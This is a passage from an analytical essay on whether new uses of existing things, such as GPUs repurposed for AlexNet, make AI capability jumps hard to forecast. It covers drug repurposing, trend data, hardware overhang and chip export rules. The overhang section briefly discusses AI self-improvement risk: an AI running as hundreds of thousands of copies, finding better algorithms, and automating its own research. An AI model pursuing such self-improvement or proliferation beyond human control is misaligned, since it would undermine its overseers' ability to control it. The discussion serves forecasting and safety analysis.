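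In a second version, the system works through an endless numbered list of computer programs, running a little of each in turn. It copies each switch only if the program with the same number finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. So no procedure can determine, for every switch, whether it will ever matter, even though the observer has a complete list of the switches.

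This result supports Kauffman's general idea but also shows that its consequences are limited. Some programs obviously finish, so an observer can often be sure that a particular switch will matter, but no method works for all programs. Similarly, someone could guess a particular use even without a complete list of uses. Steinkraus and colleagues, for example, correctly identified neural networks as a use for GPUs in 2005.

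Palessandro's system is also invented, and he does not show that screwdrivers or organisms behave like it. He points out that a finite system can be impossible to list in practice, if listing it would take more time, memory or energy than anyone has. This practical limit may be the limit that matters for a screwdriver.

### Broad categories and rough odds

The fourth step is that probabilities cannot be assigned without a list of possible uses. Kauffman and Roli write that "we do not even know what can happen", so any prediction about new uses would be a guess, possibly an informed one, whose error nobody could estimate. Longo and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the number of particles in a system may be unknown, but each new particle is of a known kind and has known odds of appearing.

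A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by using broad categories. The 17 classes of disease in the drug study covered most later uses, including ones that nobody had foreseen, and a final category called "anything else" can cover the rest. The study's rate of exaptation also provides a basis for rough odds. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014) praises another solution, a computer model of how artifacts evolve that needs no fixed list at the start because users can add new attributes as they think of them.

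Statisticians can estimate the chance of something new without knowing what it will be. Suppose a shop collects 200 reports of how customers have used a screwdriver, and 30 of the uses appear in only one report each. The chance that the next report describes a use not yet on the list is about 30 in 200, or 15%, by a method that Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed.

In 2014 Tria, Strogatz and colleagues built a mathematical model of Kauffman's idea that each novelty makes others possible. They imagined drawing colored balls from an urn and adding balls in several colors not yet in the urn whenever a color came up for the first time. The model predicts how quickly new colors appear, and its predictions matched records of people editing Wikipedia and listening to music online.

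These methods assume that the future will resemble the past in some respects. If screwdriver users suddenly acquired electricity, the 15% would be too low. But forecasters can measure their error afterwards by comparing their guesses with what happened, even if they cannot calculate it beforehand. Kauffman and Roli's argument therefore rules out a complete table of probabilities, but not a useful estimate. Kauffman's wording is sometimes milder. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) describes evolutionary innovations as "typically" or "often" unprestatable, which leaves room for exceptions.

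### Critics and replies

Kauffman and Roli also claim that mathematics based on set theory, its usual foundation, cannot describe how new uses emerge. Two sets are identical if they have the same members, but nobody can establish that two objects will always have the same uses. They conclude that there are no numbers or equations in this domain.

That goes too far. A vague collection is hard to treat as a set, but researchers can still count observed uses, as Andriani and colleagues did for drugs. Mathematicians can also use the urn model to describe the rate at which new uses appear.

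The journal published its reviewers' comments on *The World Is Not a Theorem*. Both reviewers liked the article, but one objected that its argument was about systems that manipulate symbols without regard to meaning, and that other kinds of mathematics might do better. This reviewer suggested the title "The world is not a syntactic theorem". Kauffman and Roli clarified the text and cited some of the alternatives, but kept their title.

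The other reviewer asked whether the limit lies in what people can know or in the world itself. If, for example, a list of the positions of all an organism's molecules would in principle be enough, then the limit is only human ignorance. Kauffman and Roli replied that they think the limit is "ontological", meaning it lies in the world. Yet in the article they answer a similar objection, about an all-knowing intellect that could calculate the whole future, by saying they mean "human impossibility". Their examples support the human limit much better than the ontological one. Nobody in 1265 could have known about electrical wiring, but this does not show that the possibility was missing from the laws of physics.

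Other published criticism is less direct. Rosinger (2009) criticized a related proposal by Kauffman for a new way of building scientific theories. He doubted that such a loose process could produce theories precise enough to design an airplane Kauffman would be willing to fly in.

### Searching for new uses of old drugs

People who look for new uses rarely begin by listing everything an object could do. Felin and Singell, in *Technology*, note that the number of possible combinations of existing things is astronomically large, and ask how people find useful ones. One way is to start from a problem. According to *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses*, STMicroelectronics had been developing the basis for its motion sensors since the late 1970s, for computers, home appliances and cars. The breakthrough came in 2006, when Nintendo put the sensors in the controller of its Wii games console. Nintendo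 only had to look for something that could detect movement, whereas the sensor maker would have had to think of video games among countless other possibilities, which functional fixedness would have made harder.

Drug researchers have lists of known drugs and known diseases, so they can start a search from either. TxGNN, a neural network that researchers at Harvard and elsewhere published in 2024, covers 7,957 drugs and 17,080 diseases, or about 136 million pairs. Trained on a large map of known links between drugs, genes and diseases, it ranks the drugs for each disease. In the hardest test, the researchers hid all the known treatments for some diseases, so the network had to rely on what those diseases had in common with others. TxGNN identified the hidden treatments 49.2% more accurately than earlier methods.

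That figure is a relative improvement at finding treatments doctors already knew, and is little evidence of how many of the new suggestions would work. The network's list is also complete only for diseases that already have names.

Only trials in patients can show whether a suggestion works. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, a London company, searched a similar map for existing drugs that might help against Covid-19. They chose baricitinib, an arthritis drug, and expected it to reduce inflammation and make it harder for the virus to enter cells. In RECOVERY, a large British trial, 12% of the 4,148 patients assigned to the drug died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the 4,008 patients given usual care alone.

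Deliberate search clearly succeeded in finding a new use for baricitinib, but it is doubtful that this use counts as exaptation. The drug's benefit in the new disease may come mainly from calming the immune system, which is also how it treats arthritis, and in that case its function has not changed.

RECOVERY also gives some idea of how often a promising new use fails. Dexamethasone, tocilizumab and baricitinib reduced deaths, but hydroxychloroquine, lopinavir–ritonavir, azithromycin, colchicine and aspirin did not. Doctors chose most of these eight drugs by their own judgment, so the three successes don't show how often a computer's suggestions work. All eight had also seemed good enough to test on thousands of patients, so a program's unscreened suggestions would probably succeed much less often.

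### Unusual uses for a rope or a candle

Psychologists use the Alternative Uses Test to see whether people can think of unusual uses for an everyday object. Human judges or a computer program score the answers for originality. In 2023 Koivisto and Grassini gave a version of the test to 256 people and three chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, but the best human answers matched or beat theirs.

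*Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for 14 language models. All of them did better than the average person, but only 0.28% of their answers reached the level of the top 10% of human answers. The same model could also give both dull and original answers to the same prompt.

These tests show that a program can name uses without being given a list of them, but they are weak evidence that it can discover new ones. Its training data may include similar answers from the web, and the scoring rewards ideas that seem unusual without checking whether they work. According to the paper, high-level creativity also requires people to refine and test their ideas.

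### Whether an algorithm can find new uses

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) use the claim that uses cannot be listed in advance to argue that AI is limited. They argue that a generally intelligent agent must be able to improvise, which means noticing that something at hand could serve its goals. The agent therefore needs goals of its own. Even a bacterium has goals in a minimal sense, because it constantly rebuilds itself and must act to keep doing so. On their account, an AI system is an algorithm that turns inputs into outputs and has no goals of its own.

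Roli and colleagues conclude that because nobody can list the uses in advance, no algorithm can handle them and only organisms can take advantage of new ones. They say that this applies to robots too. They accept that AI systems may become powerful and quite general, but do not accept that such systems could reach full general intelligence.

The argument is weakest where it infers that no algorithm can find the uses because nobody can list them. An algorithm does not need a list of answers if it can produce candidates and test them. In 2019 OpenAI trained programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Some of the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to where the others were hiding, which the researchers had not known was possible. People have no complete list of uses either, so the lack of one cannot explain why people should succeed where machines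 fail.

Defenders of the argument reply that an algorithm can solve only problems its rules already contain, explicitly or implicitly. The box-riding, for example, was implicit in the simulation's physics. But if "implicit" covers everything a program turns out to be able to do, no discovery by a program could count against the claim.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, used Robin, a group of language-model agents it had built, to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed experiments and analyzed the results. It chose ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which FutureHouse said nobody had suggested for this disease before. In laboratory tests, the drug helped retinal cells clear away waste. People carried out the experiments, and the drug would still need trials in patients, but Roli and colleagues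 had said that only organisms could propose new uses for existing objects.

Roli and colleagues also claimed that mathematical insight is beyond algorithms, citing Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so this part of the argument now looks wrong, at least if a proof is evidence of insight.

Some researchers still see a limit on how far AI systems can depart from what they have learned. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports a researcher named Zahavy's view that one system, the AI Scientist, only recombines existing concepts. Another, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, needs a clear error score that it can reduce step by step. These limits may matter for scientific revolutions, but they are less of an obstacle to finding new uses. The fish spear recombines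 two existing objects, a screwdriver and a stick, and its user can clearly measure whether it works by whether it catches fish.

Kauffman's latest position on AI is narrower. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, accept that the output of current systems is somewhat unpredictable, but deny that it is unprestatable. They say true novelty requires the range of possibilities itself to change unpredictably, as in evolution and human art. They are right in one sense about language models, which build every answer from a fixed set of word fragments, but novelists also build every book from a fixed alphabet. Kauffman and Roli argued in reply to Borges that meaning comes from readers and their history, and people can read and act on a model's answers just as they can with a novel.

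Others have looked for the missing novelty in randomness. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* suggests that new behavior might come from tiny numerical errors that a network can amplify into different answers. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) holds that randomness alone is not enough, because a purely random process produces valuable ideas only by accident. It argues that a system can follow rules and still vary enough to produce new and valuable ideas in a controlled way.

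The argument about goals has held up better than the argument about lists. People chose the disease for Robin and set the rules of hide-and-seek, so in neither case did a machine decide what was worth doing. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) separate these two issues in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, judging AI agents to be creative in what they produce, though not at the highest level, but to lack key aspects of creativity as a process, including its personal and social sides. Whether ripasudil can treat macular degeneration depends on its effect on the eye, not on whether Robin wanted to find a treatment.

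## Whether repurposing makes jumps in AI capability hard to foresee

A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is well above what the earlier trend predicted. AlexNet's win in 2012 looks like one, and its creators trained it on cards made for games. Anyone who also accepts Kauffman's claim that nobody can list future uses in advance might argue as follows:

1. Major advances in AI depend on components that people built for something else.
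2. Nobody can foresee such new uses.
3. If nobody can foresee a use that an advance depends on, nobody can foresee the advance.
4. Nobody can therefore foresee major advances in AI.

Much of the history of AI since 2012 does not fit the claim that advances come from repurposed components. The transformer's developers planned to apply it to images, and Nvidia designed tensor cores for neural networks. Repurposing accounts for only some advances, so it can make only some jumps in capability hard to foresee.

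People can foresee some new uses of a component even if they cannot list them all. Inventors at Microsoft named machine learning as a use for GPUs in 2003, nine years before AlexNet.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference that an advance is hard to foresee because the repurposing behind it was. Someone in 2005 could have expected AI researchers to have far more computing power by 2015 without guessing that gamers would pay for its development. Knowing about a new use is also not enough to predict its effects. By 2011 Cireşan's group had used GPUs to recognize traffic signs with half the human error rate, yet *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) says AlexNet's win a year later still rocked the field.

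A more modest version of the argument survives, which is that AI performance departs from its earlier trend when researchers adopt a repurposed component, so extrapolation fails. Trend data can test this claim.

### AlexNet and two years of earlier results

The best program in the 2010 ImageNet contest had an error rate of 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and the best in 2011 had 25.8%. Another drop of the same size would have put the 2012 winner at 23.4%. AlexNet won with 16.4%, while every other team that year had an error rate of at least 25%.

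AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* expresses the gap in years of progress. The error rate fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points the next year, which is almost four years of progress in one. AlexNet was therefore about three years ahead of the trend. But a point is harder to gain when few errors remain, so AI Impacts also used two measures that allow for this:

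| Measure of progress | Change from 2010 to 2011 | Change from 2011 to 2012 | AlexNet's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 years |
| Base-2 logarithm of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 years |
| 1 divided by the error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years |

AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than ten years, and AlexNet is not one by any of these measures. It still clearly departed from the trend, since extrapolation would have missed its error rate by seven points.

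The trend is very weak evidence because it rests on two contests. AlexNet's lead on the simplest measure would have been about a year and a half if the 2011 winner had done one percentage point better, and more than six years if it had done one point worse. Nobody can tell from these data whether 2012 was a rare event or 2011 was a slow year.

Even after the jump, AlexNet's error rate was more than three times that of the better of two human annotators in AI Impacts' comparison, whose rate was 5.1%.

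### Training compute before and after 2010

Training compute has a much longer record than ImageNet. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated how many calculations went into the final training run of 123 well-known systems, the earliest from 1952. They then worked out how long training compute took to double:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time |
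|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months |
| 2010 to 2022, excluding the largest models | 72 | 5.7 months |
| Late 2015 to 2022, largest models only | 16 | 9.9 months |

Around 2010, the growth of compute sped up from about 50-fold per decade to about two-million-fold. But Sevilla and colleagues found no noticeable discontinuity at the transition, and their estimates hardly change if the newer period starts in 2012 instead of 2010. A forecaster would have needed several years of data to be sure that growth had sped up.

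Repurposed GPUs explain part of the faster growth. Over the 12 years to 2022, compute doubled about 25 times, compared with about seven at the old pace. Cireşan's group found that a GPU was about 50 times faster than a CPU, which accounts for fewer than six of the roughly 18 extra doublings. This calculation is rough, since GPUs also improved faster than CPUs afterwards, but it suggests that most of the growth came from later chip redesigns, larger numbers of chips and longer training runs.

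The clearest leap in compute use came in late 2015. Starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, a few models used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time. Sevilla and colleagues attribute this to the larger budgets of big companies. GPUs were already an established tool for neural networks, so this leap came from spending rather than from a new use for the hardware. But the evidence that these models form a separate group is not strong. Sevilla and colleagues first picked them out by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that matched, and they say that other readings of the data are possible.

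Extrapolating a trend can also fail when no jump occurs. In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that pace, it would grow about 1,500-fold in three years. In a later analysis cited by Sevilla and colleagues, Lyzhov found that GPT-3, the most demanding model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as the most demanding model of 2017. Amodei and Hernandez had data on 15 systems, and a few exceptional ones can skew a short trend, so the error did not depend on an unforeseen use of a component.

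### A stock of hardware waiting for a method

Computing power that already exists for other purposes could, in principle, produce a jump of its own. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many copies of a powerful AI already exists by the time somebody writes the software. Owners could then immediately divert the hardware to AI. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes the software, attributing the overhang to earlier algorithms that made poor use of the available machines.

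For example, suppose researchers' computing power doubles every year, and each doubling adds 5 points to a test score that now stands at 20. Other machines have 64 times as much power, but the researchers' programs cannot run on them. Then somebody finds a way to run the programs on those machines. A 64-fold increase is six doublings, so the score rises from 20 to 50.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
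|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new method | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| New method uses all the machines at once | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| New method uses them better each year | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

Someone who follows only the test score sees six years of progress arrive in one. Counting the machines beforehand would show that the jump can't exceed 30 points, even if the method is still unknown, because the limit depends on the ratio of unused computing power to the power already in use.

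The last row of the table represents the main objection. A method that uses the whole stock well probably has a worse predecessor that used some of it badly. If so, the score climbs quickly but doesn't jump. GPUs followed this pattern. They trained neural networks 3.3 times as fast as CPUs in 2005, about 13 times as fast in 2009, and about 50 times as fast in the work of Cireşan's group soon afterwards. The three groups tested different networks against different CPU programs, so the figures are not a precise series, but they show researchers drawing on the stock of gaming hardware over several years.

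Much of the existing stock of hardware may also be unusable. Ethereum miners owned GPUs worth billions of dollars, but most had connections too slow for training large models. Epoch AI distinguishes algorithms that help mainly at large scale from those that help on any hardware. Only the first kind benefits especially from a large stock, and researchers testing it on a small machine might not notice how good it is.

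Some people have used the overhang argument as a reason to build AI quickly. They argue that if developers use new hardware for AI as soon as it is available, no backlog accumulates and progress stays gradual. If Anyone Builds It, a website accompanying a book on the dangers of AI, calls this a bad argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* It says that intelligence probably has thresholds, and compares the case to human evolution. Each step from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was small, yet the whole change was too fast for other animals to adapt. It adds that an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might be clever enough to find better algorithms.

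That last point is more useful, because more efficient algorithms would create a new overhang on hardware that was fully in use the day before. Developing AI faster would not prevent this. The comparison with evolution helps forecasters less because it doesn't show where a threshold lies. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a similar feedback loop, in which AI systems automate AI research and improve their own algorithms without new hardware. It treats a shortage of compute for experiments as the best objection. A field can have more than enough chips to run its models but too few to test new ideas.

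AI Impacts' version of the overhang, in which one powerful system quickly becomes many, no longer depends on repurposed hardware. Training a model with 100 billion weights on ten trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in three months, the developer needs machines that perform about 7.7 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Writing one fragment takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so a copy that writes ten fragments per second needs 2 × 10¹² operations per second. The training machines could therefore run about 385,000 copies at full speed, or nearly 40,000 at a tenth of that speed. Anyone who knows the size of a training run can make this estimate before the model exists.

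Gamers' hardware is now a much smaller reserve of computing power, relative to what AI already uses, than it was in 2012, when researchers had hardly used it. Nvidia now gets 93% of its revenue from data centers, so even a new method that could use every gaming card sold this year would add little to the computing power that AI companies are buying anyway. Revenue is only a rough measure of computing power, and gamers still own cards from earlier years, but neither fact is enough to bring the ratio close to its 2012 level.

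### Predicting the frontier with a straight line

Forecasters can often predict overall AI progress without knowing what will cause it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024.

Epoch AI's published scores put OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6 in September 2024 and GPT-5 at 150.0 in August 2025. A straight line through those two points predicts 162.4 for June 9, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The match is partly luck, since the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8 and Epoch AI revises old scores as new results come in. Still, extending the line ten months past GPT-5 predicted the new model's level without any information about its architecture, training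 or chips.

The same line predicts 168.6 for November 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, put that model at 174, about five points above the line, or four months ahead of the trend. Part of the difference may come from a change in scoring, since the newsletter gives the previous record, by GPT-6 Astra, as 169, while Lee gives it as 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If the whole scale shifted up by three points, Fable 5.2 would be only about two months ahead.

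A larger break came in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models. The previous best score was 130.0, set in June, and non-reasoning models were improving by about 6 points a year. At that rate, the top score would have been about 131 in September, but o1-mini scored 136.6, ten months ahead of the trend. After that, scores rose more than twice as fast.

This is the best recent evidence for the modest version of the argument. Reasoning models grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, a new use for existing models. A forecaster who extrapolated the old trend in mid-2024 would have been badly wrong within a year. But chain-of-thought prompting was public in 2022, well before it had its full effect on the index, much as the use of GPUs for neural networks was known before AlexNet.

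The straight line also depends on how Epoch AI builds its scale, just as AlexNet's lead depended on the measure of error. Forecasters can't predict from a single number which abilities will improve. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics part of the index but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. At the usual pace, the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the institute sets for its employees. An accurate forecast of the index would not have settled whether either of the top two could do that job.

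### ARC-AGI-3 in eight months

Scores on a single test can change much faster than the index. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. People could solve all of them, but leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 easily topped the test by July. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

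Over the same eight months, the best score on the Epoch index rose from 158.6 to 174. That was about one and a half times the usual pace, but far less abrupt than a rise from almost zero to 79%.

A simple model shows how both can happen together. Suppose that winning a game takes four discoveries, such as what the controls do and what counts as winning. An agent that makes each discovery 30% of the time wins 0.8% of its games, while one that makes each 95% of the time wins 81%. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect in sums with several digits. The real test has its own scoring rules, so these figures are only an illustration.

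GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by 30 points because of the setup around the model, so a prediction of "the ARC-AGI-3 score" is incomplete unless it specifies the setup. Developers had also known about the test since March and had strong reason to work on the skills it requires. Nothing in the published results points to a repurposed component. A steep rise on one test is therefore poor evidence of exaptation, and forecasters should expect such rises whether or not developers repurpose components.

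### Whether specialized chips leave less to repurpose

Thompson and Spanuth argue that computing is splitting up. For decades most users relied on the same kind of general-purpose processor, and everyone benefited when it improved. Users with enough money and suitable problems are now moving to specialized chips.

Their explanation is mainly economic. Suppose a specialized chip offers ten times the performance of a CPU for the same money. From 2000 to 2004, CPU performance per dollar improved by 48% a year, so a CPU would have caught up in about six years. Since 2008 it has improved by less than 10% a year, so catching up would take at least 24 years. Because the advantage now lasts at least four times as long, the cost of designing a specialized chip is much easier to justify.

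Thompson and Spanuth compare this with the electric motor. Around 1917 the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a home motor for $11.50 that customers could attach to hand-operated appliances. Manufacturers later built a different motor into each appliance. An owner can try a detachable motor on a new device, but the motor inside a blender is harder to get at and suits only a blender.

Specialized chips do best on work that splits into parallel pieces, follows a regular pattern, needs few memory accesses and tolerates imprecise numbers. Those conditions also limit what else the chips can do. In 2018 most software could not run on a GPU, and Google's TPU could handle only neural networks. Bitcoin mining chips are the extreme case, since they can only mine.

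Surprises like that of 2012 are probably becoming rarer for chips, but developers now find new uses for the models that run on them. Restricting a chip to "only neural networks" limits it much less than it seemed to in 2018, because neural networks are now used to predict protein shapes, control robot arms and generate playable worlds. A chip that does little besides multiplying matrices can run all of these.

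New uses of AI models may be harder to anticipate than new uses of chips. A chip can't have much effect in a new role until somebody buys it in large numbers, and those orders show up in sales figures. A new use for an existing model may need only a different prompt, and millions of people can copy it the same day.

Specialization also makes overhangs more uneven. Thompson and Spanuth expect applications that do not suit specialized chips to end up in a "slow lane", dependent on general-purpose processors that hardly improve. A new AI method that does not suit these chips has no large stock of hardware to run on. If someone later reformulates it as large matrix multiplications, it gains access to far more computing power than AlexNet's creators could have bought. Danieli and colleagues did something similar for recurrent networks. Forecasters worried about sudden jumps should therefore pay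 attention to methods that perform well for their size but run badly on current chips.

### Export rules and gaming cards

Governments that restrict AI chips have to decide which chips count as AI chips. The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China and has changed its rules several times. The version the Commerce Department issued in October 2023 shows why that decision is difficult.

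Under the licensing rule, a chip's score was its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it worked on. A chip that performed 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scored 4,800. Any chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a license. A chip with a lower score, down to 1,600, could also need one, but only if it packed enough performance into a small area and its maker had designed or marketed it for data centers.

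The lower threshold thus depended on what the maker intended a chip for, which is a poor guide to how it will be used in cases of exaptation. The cards used to train AlexNet were clearly designed and marketed for gaming, so they would have counted as gaming products. A threshold based on speed alone avoids this problem but restricts cards that most buyers want for games. Nvidia's fastest gaming card in 2023, the RTX 4090, scored above 4,800, so Nvidia released a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D.

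Buyers in China used gaming cards for AI. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that workshops there had removed the processors from thousands of Nvidia gaming cards and mounted them on new circuit boards for this purpose. In exaptation terms, the new boards were secondary adaptations. It is unclear from the report how much of China's AI work ran on such cards.

Gaming cards are better suited to running AI models than to training large ones. Training a large model takes many chips that exchange data quickly, which a collection of gaming cards does poorly, as the Ethereum miners found. Running a finished model is much easier, provided the model is small and its developer has published the weights.

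Using results up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card then available for under $2,500, could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag may be longer in everyday use, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

More recent scores suggest a lag near the upper end of that range. In April 2026 Alibaba released a version of Qwen 3.6 with 35 billion weights. Compressed to 4 bits each, the weights take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits in the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory. The model scored 145.0 on the Epoch index, about the same as the best model of March 2025, so it was a little over a year behind, or between about 10 and 16 months given the uncertainty in its score.

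Export rules for data-center chips can therefore slow training, and they limit how many copies of a model a company can run. They can't keep an ability off gaming cards once somebody publishes a small model that has it. If the lag stays near a year, governments that find a dangerous ability in a leading model have roughly that much warning before a comparable model could run on a gaming card.
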